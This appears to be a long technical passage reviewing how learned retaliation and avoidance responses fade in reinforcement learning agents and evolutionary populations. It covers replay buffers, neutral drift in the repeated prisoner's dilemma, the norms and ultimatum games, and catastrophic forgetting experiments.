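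Prioritised sampling can make the learner draw recent accidental defections more often, but it doesn't change which transitions the buffer keeps, so it can't bring back defections that have already left. In one version, Schaul and colleagues make the chance of drawing a transition proportional to the size of its temporal-difference error raised to the power 0.6. If the error on an accidental defection is 100 times the usual error, the learner draws it about 16 times as often, so one appears every 20 batches instead of every 312.

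Prioritized replay can also miss errors caused by interference, because the learner recalculates a transition's priority only when it replays that transition. Once the agent has learned to predict the result of a defection, the stored error is small and the sampler rarely picks that transition. If training on cooperative rounds later distorts the prediction, the stored error stays small, so the sampler is still unlikely to pick the transition that would correct it.

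Lee, Lee and Hasuo (2020), in *Predictive PER*, found a second problem. The original method gives each new transition the highest priority seen so far in training, which never falls. As errors shrink, new routine transitions enter with far higher priorities than older ones and displace them from the batches. Lee and colleagues link this to severe forgetting in some Atari games. Starting each transition at its actual error prevented the forgetting in only some of their five test games, while limiting extreme priorities prevented it in all five.

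Saxena and Scheinker favour transitions that look unusual compared with the rest of the buffer, regardless of their errors. They trained agents on a fixed set of 40,000 transitions from a grid world, 5% of them from a rarely visited region. From starting points in that region, agents reached the goal 88.2% of the time with uniform sampling and 88.8% with prioritised sampling. When half of each batch came from the most unusual tenth of the data, they reached it 97.8% of the time. A defection amid long cooperation is also unusual, so the method should favour it. However, no transitions were discarded in their experiment, whereas a sliding buffer eventually discards even the most unusual ones.

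### When forgiving becomes the better response

An agent may stop retaliating even if it trains on plenty of data from the steps after a defection, because the same observation can come from a different kind of partner. Suppose the agent has just cooperated while its partner defected, and the discount factor is 0.9.

Early in training, the partner is probably a persistent defector. If the agent defects from now on, it earns 1 in every round:

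1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

If the agent cooperates once more before giving up, it earns 0 in this round and the rewards worth 10 start a round later. They are then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is 1 less than the agent would get by retaliating.

Once cooperation is established, a partner that defects is more likely to be a tit-for-tat player that did so by mistake. It copies the agent's last move, which was cooperation, so it will cooperate in the coming round whatever the agent does now. If the agent forgives the defection, both players cooperate from then on, for a discounted return of 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30.

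If the agent retaliates once, it earns 4 against a cooperating partner. In the next round the partner copies that defection while the agent returns to cooperation and earns 0. Mutual cooperation resumes in the third round, so the total is

4 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 28.3

If the agent keeps playing tit-for-tat, the two players take turns defecting. The agent earns 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on, which is worth 4 / (1 − 0.81), or about 21.

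| Response to the defection | Persistent defector | Tit-for-tat partner that slipped |
|---|---|---|
| Forgive once, then adapt to the partner | 9 | 30 |
| Retaliate once, then adapt to the partner | 10 | 28.3 |
| Play tit-for-tat throughout | 10 | 21 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 30 |

Retaliating by mistake therefore loses more reward than forgiving by mistake, provided the agent adapts afterwards. If p is the probability that the partner is a persistent defector, forgiving once earns an expected 9p + 30(1 − p) and retaliating once earns 10p + 28.3(1 − p). Retaliation is better only if p exceeds 63%. An agent that can't adapt, and must either play tit-for-tat throughout or always cooperate, should choose tit-for-tat if p exceeds about 47%. Once persistent defectors have disappeared, p is far below both thresholds.

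An agent that stops retaliating for this reason has unlearned the response. Anastassacos and colleagues similarly argue that tit-for-tat persists as a norm in a population only if the agents who play it keep meeting both unconditional defectors and unconditional cooperators.

These returns do not include the effect on a partner that is still learning. Such a partner may begin to defect on purpose once its accidental defections go unpunished. The agent could learn this from later experience, but only after the deliberate defections had begun.

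### What the agent needs in order to learn this

A Q-learner can reach these figures only if its state includes its own last move. If it sees only its partner's last move, as in the earlier examples, then when it retaliates against a slip, it earns 4 and sees that its partner has cooperated, a state it values at 30. The new evidence for retaliating is 4 + 0.9 × 30 = 31, which is higher than the 30 for forgiving. The partner defects in response one round later, when the agent is already cooperating, so the agent attributes the loss to cooperation.

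If the state includes both players' last moves, the agent can tell that it has just defected against a cooperator and is about to be punished for it. That state is worth 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27, so the estimated value of retaliating is 4 + 0.9 × 27 = 28.3, which is correct. Anastassacos and colleagues state more generally that an agent can value a defection properly only if the consequences appear in the trajectory it learns from.

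The agent also has to try forgiving. Suppose a tabular agent has learned from persistent defectors that retaliating is worth 10 and forgiving is worth 9. It then meets tit-for-tat partners who sometimes defect by mistake, and it answers every mistake with tit-for-tat. Its estimate for retaliating rises towards 21, but its estimate for forgiving stays at 9 because it never forgives. The estimated advantage of retaliating therefore grows from 1 towards 12, even though forgiving would earn 30.

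Random exploration can break this pattern quickly. Each forgiven slip supplies evidence of 30. If the learner draws that transition eight times with a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for forgiving rises from 9 to

30 − 21 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 20.96

This is just below the 21.05 for continued tit-for-tat, and a second forgiven slip raises it well above that. Two transitions out of a million can therefore be enough to end retaliation. Two strict tit-for-tat players also have many chances to discover forgiveness, since each faces the same choice every second round until an accident ends the cycle of retaliation.

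An agent that sees only the last round responds the same way to accidental and hostile defections, so learning to forgive accidents also removes its defence against a persistent defector. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) describes generous tit-for-tat, which forgives some defections at random, as averaging over the possible causes. It proposes that the agent instead infer its partner's hidden intention from the moves it observes, while also learning how the partner responds. Such an agent could forgive accidents and still retaliate against hostile partners.

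### Old data about partners who have changed

Keeping old defections for longer creates the opposite problem, because they show how former partners behaved. After 500,000 steps of cooperation, the million-transition buffer still holds 150,000 old after-defection transitions. At one accident per 10,000 steps, the agent has added only 50 new ones. The old transitions outnumber the new until about 333 steps before the last old one leaves the buffer.

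For almost a million steps, therefore, nearly all the agent's evidence about defection comes from persistent defectors, although its present partners would return to cooperation immediately. The evidence then reverses within a few hundred steps. The agent's response would take longer to change, but researchers could easily mistake a sudden fall in retaliation around this time for catastrophic forgetting when it is really delayed unlearning.

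In *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) explain the general problem, which is that an agent using ordinary replay tries to learn one best response to all the policies its partners have ever followed. Barfuss (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in the Infinite Memory Limit*, shows that the difficulty also arises without neural networks. He compared table-based learners with an idealised learning path. Replaying experiences in their original order kept a single agent close to that path but did not help when two agents learned together, because the method ignored the other agent's actions.

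*A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) recounts that early researchers avoided stale data by switching replay off or keeping only recent transitions. Foerster and colleagues tested the first option in the video game StarCraft, with teams of three or five soldiers and a separate learner for each soldier. Agents without replay performed worse than agents with ordinary replay, even though the replayed data was outdated. Foerster and colleagues attribute this to the narrow experience of agents that have almost stopped exploring. When a random action takes such an agent to an unusual state, it relies on values that are old or that updates for other states have distorted. The same combination of freezing and interference threatens an unused retaliatory response, although the StarCraft agents shared a reward and had no reason to retaliate against one another.

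#### Importance weights

Foerster and colleagues' first correction weights each stored transition by the probability of the other agents' recorded actions under their present policies, divided by the probability under the policies they followed at the time. A tit-for-tat partner defects after the agent cooperates about once in 10,000 times, so an old transition in which a persistent defector did this gets a weight of about 0.0001. If all 150,000 old transitions were of this kind, together they would count as much as 15 new ones, and the 50 recent slips would outweigh them.

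Very uneven weights make learning noisy, so Foerster and colleagues limited them to between 0.01 and 2. With that lower limit, the old transitions count for as much as 1,500 new ones and outweigh the slips by thirty to one. In StarCraft, the weights improved only slightly on ordinary replay, and only for networks without memory. As exploration declined, most weights became very small, which left few transitions with much influence on training.

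#### Fingerprints

The second correction keeps the old data at full weight but labels it. Foerster and colleagues added the training iteration and exploration rate to the network's input and called the pair a fingerprint. This greatly improved results for networks without memory, and adding importance weights brought no further gain. With three soldiers, neither correction helped networks with memory, which could already infer the stage of training from how random the recorded play looked. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents fingerprints as one way to reduce the problem.

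A network that receives a fingerprint could learn that early defections came from persistent defectors and late ones from slips. It might then retaliate when the fingerprint is early and forgive when it is late. If a persistent defector appeared late in training, the agent would wrongly forgive it, even though the network could still retaliate given an early fingerprint. A checkpoint test of such an agent should use both early and late fingerprints, since testing only late ones could make intact retaliation look lost.

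#### Choosing how much old data to keep

Reservoir sampling makes stale data last much longer. Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025), in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, calculate that when a learner averages over its entire history, the bias from an earlier period shrinks only to 1/(n + 1) of its size after n times as many steps as that period lasted. In the reservoir from the table, recent slips would outnumber the 300,000 old defections in the agent's history only three billion steps after cooperation began. Zhang and colleagues use a buffer that discards its oldest entries, partly so that their agents can adapt to changes in the game.

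A gentler option is to let old data lose influence gradually. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses old, high-priority data that continues to dominate sampling after it has stopped being useful. It estimates how much the policy has changed from the number of updates since a sample was collected, and the sample's useful contribution falls exponentially with that change. A retaliating agent would then stop treating slips as hostility sooner, but it would also be left with almost no data on real defectors sooner.

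Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on whether the defectors will return. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same choice in simulated walking robots by comparing a buffer that kept everything with one that kept only the latest 10,000 transitions. When the robot's motors weakened permanently, the short buffer raised the average score from 177 to 323. When the motors alternated between normal and weak, the short buffer lowered the score from 481 to 290, because the robot had discarded data that became useful again.

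Yang and colleagues also derive the weight that old data should receive if the change is permanent. In the simplest case, with M as the difference between the old and new values, σ as the noise in each observation, and n_old and n_new as the numbers of observations, the best weight on the old average is

(σ² / n_new) / (M² + σ² / n_old + σ² / n_new)

Forgiving was worth 9 against a persistent defector and is worth 30 after a slip, so M is 21. If σ is 5 and the agent has 100 recent observations, the old data should get less than 0.1% of the weight. But this formula optimizes only the estimate for present partners. If persistent defectors might return, the old transitions are the agent's only evidence of how to respond to them, and the robot results suggest keeping those transitions.

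## Population models in which retaliators drift away when nobody defects

A population can lose retaliation even if no member changes its behaviour. In evolutionary game theory, each player has a fixed strategy, and strategies that earn more leave more copies in the next generation. Retaliation disappears if retaliators leave fewer copies than other players.

When nobody defects, tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators make the same moves and earn the same payoffs. Their shares of the population then change only by chance, which biologists call neutral drift. Suppose each member of the next generation copies a randomly chosen member of the current one. If half the population plays tit-for-tat, that share typically moves by about 5 percentage points in one generation in a population of 100, and by 0.5 points in a population of 10,000. The share is as likely to rise as to fall, but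 the changes accumulate until one strategy has replaced the other. If 90% play tit-for-tat at the start, tit-for-tat takes over in 90% of populations and unconditional cooperation in the other 10%.

### One full cycle

In the dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator, ten rounds give the following totals.

| Player's strategy | Against always cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect |
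|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 40 | 13 | 10 |

In a population of defectors, each defector earns 10 and a single tit-for-tat player earns 9. Tit-for-tat players do better than defectors only once they make up more than 1/18 of the population, because they then meet each other often enough. In a small population, they can reach that share by chance. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives a probability of 0.013 that one tit-for-tat player takes over a population of defectors in a similar game among 100 players, compared with 0.01 for a strategy with no advantage.

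In a population of tit-for-tat players, each player earns 30 and a rare defector earns 13. An unconditional cooperator also earns 30, so its strategy can spread by random drift. If unconditional cooperators reach a share z, a rare defector earns 40z + 13(1 − z), which exceeds 30 when z is above 63%. Without defectors, every player earns 30 on both sides of this threshold, so the population's payoffs don't show whether defectors could invade.

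If defectors arrive when the share of tit-for-tat players is just above the threshold, they multiply at first. Tit-for-tat players then earn more than unconditional cooperators and recover enough to turn the invasion back. If only 5% of the population still plays tit-for-tat, the defectors take over, income falls to 10, and the cycle can start again.

Luck is not the only thing that favours unconditional cooperators. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2014), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that a tit-for-tat player has to observe and interpret its partner's last move, which may be costly. It also gets drawn into vendettas when someone defects by mistake. Even a small cost c per round changes the process from drift into steady decline. In their equations, if no defectors are present, the share y of tit-for-tat players changes at the rate

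−c × y × (1 − y)

With c = 0.04, the retaliators' share falls from 90% to 10% in about 110 units of time. In one unit, a payoff advantage of 1 multiplies a strategy's odds by about 2.7. A larger population slows neutral drift but not this decline.

### Mutation and the return of retaliators

Toupo and colleagues modelled defection, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation in an infinitely large population, where chance has no effect. Without mutation, the cost of tit-for-tat leads to permanent defection. They then let one strategy occasionally mutate into one other. Each of the six possible one-way mutations produces a stable, repeating cycle for some mutation rates and costs. The cycle always runs from defection to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation and back towards defection.

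The population can cycle even if mutation never creates retaliators. In one example, defectors turn into unconditional cooperators with probability 0.08, and playing tit-for-tat lowers a player's payoff by 0.04 per round. Defectors are nearly absent for most of the cycle and return in brief spikes. Tit-for-tat recovers during those spikes because some retaliators always survive in an infinite population.

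These cycles exist for arbitrarily small mutation rates if the cost is also small enough. In many cases, though, a state close to universal defection is also stable, so the starting point determines whether the population cycles or stays near defection. When all strategies mutate into each other at the same rate, every starting point leads to the cycle for some range of parameters. Toupo and colleagues credit the discovery to Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, who in 2005 found the same cycle in finite populations, with the population close to tit-for-tat nearly all the time.

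### Two learners instead of a population

Galla (2011), in *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning*, replaced the population with two players who learn. Each keeps a score, called an attraction, for always cooperating, always defecting and tit-for-tat. One choice of strategy covers ten rounds of the dilemma. After seeing the opponent's choice j, the player updates its attraction to every strategy k:

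A(k) ← (1 − λ) A(k) + payoff of k against j

The player then chooses each strategy with probability proportional to exp(βA), where β sets how strongly the player favours high scores. The parameter λ is the rate of memory loss. At λ = 0 all past games count equally, and at λ = 1 only the latest one counts.

Unlike Q-learning, this rule also updates strategies the player did not use, based on what they would have earned. Galla subtracts 0.08 per round from tit-for-tat's payoff for its complexity, so tit-for-tat falls 0.08 further behind unconditional cooperation each time the opponent chooses a cooperative strategy. It gains 0.73 on unconditional cooperation each time the opponent chooses to defect throughout, because it loses only the first round. Tit-for-tat therefore keeps pace with unconditional cooperation if the opponent chooses defection about 10% of the time.

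Memory loss limits the decline of tit-for-tat when defection is rarer than that. With λ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the gap between the two attractions cannot exceed 0.08 / 0.01 = 8, even if the opponent never defects. At that gap, the player would still choose tit-for-tat 0.45 times as often as unconditional cooperation. With perfect memory, the gap would grow without limit and tit-for-tat would disappear.

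Galla first solved the case in which players observe enough of each other's choices between updates to know the exact probabilities. If memory loss is very low, the players end up defecting. At a somewhat higher rate, a repeating cycle becomes possible, although permanent defection also remains stable. At a still higher rate, the cycle gives way to a steady mixture of mostly tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation. If the players forget almost everything, they choose nearly at random.

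With fewer observations, the cycles persist even where players who knew each other's strategies exactly would settle into a steady mixture. Each player estimates the opponent's strategy by averaging over N observed choices, so the estimate contains sampling error. These errors keep pushing the pair away from the steady mixture, and the pair spirals back towards it. The size of the swings is proportional to 1/√N, and they were still large in Galla's simulations with N = 10. On average over time, the players stayed close to tit-for-tat and seldom defected.

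Galla concludes that memory loss acts like mutation and the number of observations acts like population size. His result shows that the cycle can occur without births and deaths. Players must still evaluate whole strategies, so that a cooperative game changes the score of tit-for-tat.

### Vengefulness in the norms game

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can punish only by defecting. In Robert Axelrod's 1986 norms game, punishment is a separate act, and an inherited trait sets how willing a player is to punish. A simulation can therefore track that willingness even when nobody punishes.

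Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the game from Axelrod's description. Twenty agents each have a boldness and a vengefulness, set at one of eight levels from 0 to 1. When an agent can defect, it learns the chance that each other agent will see it, which varies at random between 0 and 1. It defects if its boldness exceeds that chance. Defecting adds 3 to its payoff and subtracts 1 from every other agent's. An agent that sees the defection punishes the defector with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. Punishing subtracts 2 from the punisher's payoff and 9 from the defector's. After four rounds, agents with payoffs well above the average leave two copies, those well below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Copies occasionally mutate.

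Agents who leave punishing to others score higher than those who punish, so vengefulness falls and boldness then rises. Axelrod tried to prevent this with a "metanorm", under which agents also punish anyone who saw a defection and didn't punish it. Vengefulness governs both kinds of punishment. In all five of his runs, each 100 generations long, the agents stopped defecting and remained vengeful.

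Galan and Izquierdo ran the same model 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations, almost every run matched Axelrod's result, but in the long term the norm usually collapsed. They identify two ways this happens.

In the first, selection works against vengefulness because the remaining defections are unlikely to be seen. An agent that lets a defection pass saves 2, but each of the 18 other observers may notice that it did so and impose a penalty of 9. Even if all of them are fully vengeful, letting a defection pass is still the better choice when the chance of being seen is below 2 / (18 × 9), or about 1.2%. Once boldness is very low, agents defect only when they are this unlikely to be seen, so forgiving agents gain an advantage.

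The second is neutral drift. When nobody defects, every agent earns the same payoff regardless of its vengefulness, so the trait changes at random as agents copy one another. By the time someone defects, vengefulness may have fallen so far that selection favours boldness instead of suppressing it.

Their further experiments support the drift explanation. Cutting the mutation rate to a tenth of its original value made the norm collapse sooner. Mutations occasionally produced bold agents, whose defections renewed selection for vengefulness. Rarer mutations left longer periods with little defection, during which vengefulness could drift. Noisier rules for choosing which agents to copy also hastened the collapse.

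Raising the reward for defecting from 3 to 10 kept the norm in place in almost all runs for 200,000 generations. The higher reward made agents slightly bolder, so defections were easier to see and agents who failed to punish them got caught. This protection depends on harsh penalties for failing to punish. When Galan and Izquierdo divided both those penalties and the payoff agents lose by imposing them by ten, while keeping the reward for defecting at 3, the norm collapsed quickly. They also doubt that the norm could last if willingness to punish defectors and willingness to punish non-punishers were separate traits.

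### An untested threat in the ultimatum game

Frequent tests preserved punishment in the norms game because agents who failed to punish suffered for it. Tests can also destroy a threat if carrying it out leaves an agent worse off than giving in.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who would refuse a low offer can induce proposers to offer more, but once it receives one, it earns more by accepting. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, analyse a version with two possible offers. A high offer gives each player 2. A low offer, if accepted, gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1. Proposers earn more on average from high offers as long as fewer than two-thirds of responders would accept a low one.

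If every proposer makes high offers, responders who would refuse a low offer earn the same as those who would accept it. Binmore and Samuelson (1999), in *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection*, treat this as a general feature of games. Equilibria that differ only in how players would act in situations that never arise form connected sets, and very small disturbances can determine whether a population stays near such a set.

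Gale and colleagues add these disturbances as a small, steady inflow of players who choose at random, half one way and half the other. Random proposers make low offers, which reward responders for accepting. Random responders replenish the supply of refusers. Let h be the share of proposers who make high offers, y the share of responders who would accept low ones, and δ_P and δ_R the rates of random behaviour among proposers and responders. When nearly all offers are high and both rates are small, the population stays in balance if

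(1 − h)(2 − 3y) = δ_P / 2
y(1 − y)(1 − h) = δ_R (y − ½)

The first line balances the inflow of low offers against the losses they bring. The second balances the reward for accepting low offers against the inflow of refusers. Dividing the second by the first gives

δ_R / δ_P = y(1 − y) / [(2 − 3y)(2y − 1)]

For y between one-half and two-thirds, the right-hand side is at least 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8, so the threat can survive only if responders are at least that many times as noisy as proposers. If they are ten times as noisy, about 47% of responders would refuse a low offer at the stable balance. At only five times, acceptance rises past two-thirds, low offers become profitable, and the threat disappears.

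The threshold is lower in the full game. With 40 units to divide and random behaviour spread evenly over all offers, proposers ended up offering 7 when both sides were equally noisy, 9 when responders were ten times as noisy as proposers, and only 2 or 3 when proposers were ten times as noisy as responders. Gale and colleagues expect responders to be noisier, because people pay less attention to a choice when little depends on it. If low offers are rare, a responder loses almost nothing by responding to them wrongly.

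The result also depends on the mix of accepting and refusing that noise pushes responders toward. If an accepted low offer gave the proposer 5 instead of 3, an even mix would no longer deter low offers, and the threat would disappear however noisy the responders were. Noise that favoured refusing could restore the threat.

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, argue that this push is the main reason for the high offers in the full game. Gale and colleagues' random responders pick any minimum demand with equal probability, so on average they demand about half the money, while selection favours demanding as little as possible. When Akdeniz and van Veelen let each mutation change a demand by only a small step, the mutation rate in their examples had to be 0.75 instead of 0.15 to produce similar offers. They also find that both versions predict fewer people at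 each higher minimum demand, which laboratory experiments contradict.

Cooperation also depends on the assumption that all mutations are equally likely. When García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, replaced this assumption with other plausible mutation patterns, cooperation declined in models of both reciprocity and punishment. Precise thresholds such as 5.8 therefore depend on particular assumptions about mutation. The effects of how often partners test a threat and whether carrying it out benefits the retaliator are more likely to apply to other learners.

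In the repeated dilemma, encounters with persistent defectors strengthen retaliation, while accidental defections by tit-for-tat partners weaken it, because forgiving them earns more than retaliating. Adding random defections to training could therefore speed up the loss of retaliation if partners always return to cooperation afterwards.

### What carries over to a single learning agent

The share of retaliators in a population corresponds to one agent's probability of retaliating, and selection corresponds to learning from reward. For some learners, the match is exact. Galla's equations for two players with perfect memory become the standard equations of evolutionary game theory when the players update slowly and know each other's action probabilities. Selection favors retaliation in proportion to how often partners defect, just as a policy-gradient agent learns about the after-defection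 state in proportion to how often it visits that state.

Mutation has two effects in a population, and a learning agent needs a different mechanism for each. Mutation introduces defectors for retaliators to respond to, and it brings back retaliators that have died out. For a learning agent, the partner's random exploration supplies the defections. The agent's own exploration can bring back retaliation, but only in rounds that follow a defection. Memory loss in Galla's model, or a penalty that applies equally to every state, keeps the probability of retaliating above zero even if no defection ever occurs.

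Population size corresponds to the number of samples behind each update. A larger population or a larger batch averages out more of the luck.

The analogy fails for an agent that stores its responses in a table. A population copies every trait in each generation, so even traits that nobody is using can drift by chance. A Q-learner's table entries for responding to defection don't change during cooperation. But an agent that scores whole strategies, as Galla's players do, can drift away from retaliation, because every cooperative game updates its score for tit-for-tat.

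Neutral drift has no preferred direction, so the average share of retaliators across many populations stays where it started. Interference in a neural network can also change an unused response, but usually in a particular direction. The linear agent that lost retaliation after 36 updates would lose it at the same point in every run because its training contained no randomness.

A researcher could use this difference to distinguish drift from interference by training many copies of one retaliating agent on cooperative rounds, each with a different random seed, and then testing how each copy responds to a defection. If the process resembles neutral drift, some copies will retaliate more than before and others less, with little change in the average, and larger batches will narrow the spread. If interference dominates, most copies will move the same way, and larger batches will not remove the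 shift. The copies need to start from the same checkpoint because networks trained separately from scratch may connect the two situations differently. Interference could then strengthen retaliation in some and weaken it in others, which would look like drift.

A shared shift would not by itself prove interference. Weight decay can also steadily weaken retaliation, much as selection does in a population where vigilance slightly lowers fitness, so the researcher would have to switch weight decay off during the test. Some of the spread could come from the network, because the shared weights carry sampling errors from cooperative rounds to the unused response.

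## Single-agent experiments on forgetting states that a good policy avoids

An agent that learns to avoid a disaster soon stops encountering it, much as a retaliating agent stops encountering defections once its partners cooperate. Single-agent experiments show how further training then affects the learned response. Because these experiments have no partner whose behaviour might have changed, an agent that returns to a disaster is making a mistake rather than adapting to a partner.

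### Falling off the same hill again

Lipton and colleagues designed a game called Adventure Seeker to provoke this kind of forgetting. The player moves along a hill that rises from position 0 on the left to position 1 on the right, starting each episode between 0.25 and 0.75. Each move takes the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The reward for each move equals the player's position, so rewards are highest near the top. The episode ends if the player falls off either end.

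The correct policy is to climb to some threshold and turn back above it. Only the last few hundredths of the slope are dangerous. A player that moves right falls about 2% of the time from 0.97, about 16% from 0.98, and half the time from 0.99.

A deep Q-network with one hidden layer of 128 units quickly learned to play well and avoid falling. With further training, it began moving right from every position, which takes a player in the middle of the hill over the edge in about 50 moves. Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the reward. In nearly all the agent's experience, higher is better, and once the falls have left the replay buffer, the network has no examples to keep it from extending that trend to the edge. The linear agent with the shared cooperate weight lost retaliation in a similar way.

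They found the same problem in Cart-Pole, a standard test in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent earns a reward of 1 per step and fails if the pole falls to either side or the cart runs off either end of the track. The deep Q-network never stopped failing, and its rate of failures per move settled at a constant level.

Lipton and colleagues tried to prevent forgetting by replaying disasters more often, but this did no better than the ordinary network. They mention the result only briefly, but it suggests that drawing old defections from the buffer more often may not be enough to preserve retaliation.

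#### A separate fear model

A second network, the fear model, did help. It estimates the probability that a state will lead to a disaster within a set number of moves, called the fear radius. Whenever the agent fails, the states within that radius go into a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode go into a safe buffer. Each buffer supplies half of every training batch for the fear model. The Q-learner subtracts the estimated probability, multiplied by a constant λ, from its update target.

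With a radius of 5 and λ = 40, every agent with a fear model stopped falling off the hill within 14 runs. Lipton and colleagues also prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, a perfect fear model lowers the average reward per move by at most λ times the share of time the best policy spends in the danger zone. At λ = 40, a policy that spends 0.1% of its time there loses at most 0.04 per move. In the Atari game Asteroids, the fear model reduced lost lives, but in Seaquest it raised the score while the agent kept dying about as often.

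The fear model differs from extra replay in several ways, and the experiments don't separate their effects. It has its own weights, so updates to the Q-network can't interfere with it, and its danger buffer keeps the disasters. It also adds a penalty of up to 40 in a game where no move earns more than 1.

Lipton and colleagues argue that the agent needs advance warning, because replaying a fall directly corrects only the value of the last move, when it may be too late to turn back. Their Cart-Pole results support this. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing, and in the bad runs the fear model reacted only in the last five moves before a failure. They therefore used a radius of 20.

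If advance warning made the difference, the failure of extra replay is weaker evidence about retaliation. An agent decides whether to retaliate in the state right after the defection, and the consequences arrive within a round or two. Replaying those transitions therefore corrects the relevant values much more directly than replaying a fall corrects the decision to keep climbing.

#### Switching learning off in Pong

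An agent might repeat a disaster simply because it picks some actions at random. *Trial without Error* tested this in Pong, using the agent whose probability of making a penalised move kept swinging after it had mastered the game. The penalty was larger than anything the agent could win in an episode. The researchers counted how often it attempted the move under four conditions:

| How the agent picks actions | Attempts per episode while learning continues | Attempts per episode with learning off |
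|---|---|---|
| At random, using the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

The attempts continued without randomness but nearly disappeared when learning was switched off. The high figure of 0.079 probably arises because an agent without randomness repeats a mistaken preference at every opportunity until another update changes it. These results suggest that continued training causes the attempts, but they do not show that stopping training makes an agent safe, since a researcher could have switched learning off when the probability was 0.3.

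### How long stored data protects an old skill

In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained agents to park a simulated car. The agents practised perpendicular parking, then diagonal parking at 25°, diagonal parking at 50°, and parallel parking, for 500,000 steps each. PPO, which discards its data after each round of updates, lost most of its skill at perpendicular parking as soon as the second task began. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains on stored experience, kept the skill until about step 1,250,000, some 750,000 steps after it last practised it.

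Nolle and colleagues credit SAC's buffer of one million transitions. The timing mostly fits. The buffer began to discard data from perpendicular parking at step 1,000,000 and held none after step 1,500,000, but a quarter of its contents still came from that task when performance started to fall. A shrinking share of old data may be enough to start the loss. But training on the third task also began at step 1,000,000, and those updates could have caused the loss. Keeping the agents on the second task for a million steps would have separated the two causes.

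When Nolle and colleagues picked a task at random for each episode, all the agents reached about the same success rates as when trained on one task alone. This suggests that they had not lost the first task because their networks were too small for all four. Drama, a method that learns a model of its environment and trains inside that model, forgot roughly as quickly as PPO.

They also trained PPO with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Without it, success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 90 percentage points between the end of each task's own training and the end of the whole sequence. The best setting reduced the fall to 76 points. Protecting a retaliating agent's weights this way might therefore help very little.

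#### When the buffer keeps everything

Keeping all the old data does not always prevent forgetting either. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained DreamerV3 agents on four grid-world tasks in turn, with a buffer that never discarded anything. These agents learn a model of the environment from stored data and then train a policy, the actor, on sequences generated by that model. In all three runs, the agents kept most of their skill at three tasks but scored only 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 on the other, a navigation task called SimpleCrossing, where 0.6 counted as a pass.

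Only the actor's behaviour had deteriorated. The model still distinguished SimpleCrossing's rewarded moments from its unrewarded ones about as well as it had during training on that task, and the average value the agents gave to states from old tasks rose from 0.84 to 0.91 over training. This is a small study, with three runs of one architecture, but it suggests that an agent with a separate actor could still rate retaliation as the better response after it has stopped retaliating. A test for retaliation therefore has to record what the agent does as well as what it predicts.

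#### Buffer drift in Montezuma's Revenge

Nolle and Nijjer both switched the task themselves, whereas in a repeated game the data changes because the agents' behaviour changes. In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) measured a similar change within Montezuma's Revenge. They divided the game into stages by score and recorded how often training drew on each of the first five. The agent trained only on the opening stage at first, later on all five at once, and then almost entirely on the latest one. After long training, the mix swung back and forth between stages.

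Their agent used prioritised replay, which exaggerates such swings, though they note that uniform sampling can also produce clear shifts. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (2020) describes the opposite imbalance. Agents that had learned a long task from demonstrations reached its later parts less often than its early parts, so most updates came from the early parts and overwrote what the agents knew about the later ones.

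Fedus and colleagues then trained the network on one stage at a time and measured its prediction errors in the others. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any stage raised the errors in all the others. In Pong, it lowered them almost everywhere. In Breakout, training on later stages harmed predictions about earlier ones more than the reverse. That pattern would put retaliation at risk, since agents learn it early and then train on the cooperation that follows.

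Separate weights helped here too. When an agent stopped improving, Fedus and colleagues made a copy of it that started each episode from the original's best position and trained only on what came next. Training the copy could not damage the original's play earlier in the game. Across the Atari games, the median improvement was 25%, far more than from doubling the original agent's training or the size of its network. In Montezuma's Revenge, the original had stalled at 6,600 points, and continuing from there raised the score to as high as 14,500.

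### Values that no update corrects

In the experiments so far, the agent trains on less of the old data while also learning something new, so the effects of the two are mixed. Panahi, Ashrafi and Du (2026), in *Endpoint Replay*, come closer to isolating what happens to a network's value estimate for a state that has dropped out of training. They used Pinball, in which an agent steers a ball around obstacles. A trained agent produced 1,000 transitions, and a new network learned from all of them for 1,000 updates, until it had some estimate of every state's value. They then reduced the new network's data to about 100 isolated transitions, taken ten steps apart.

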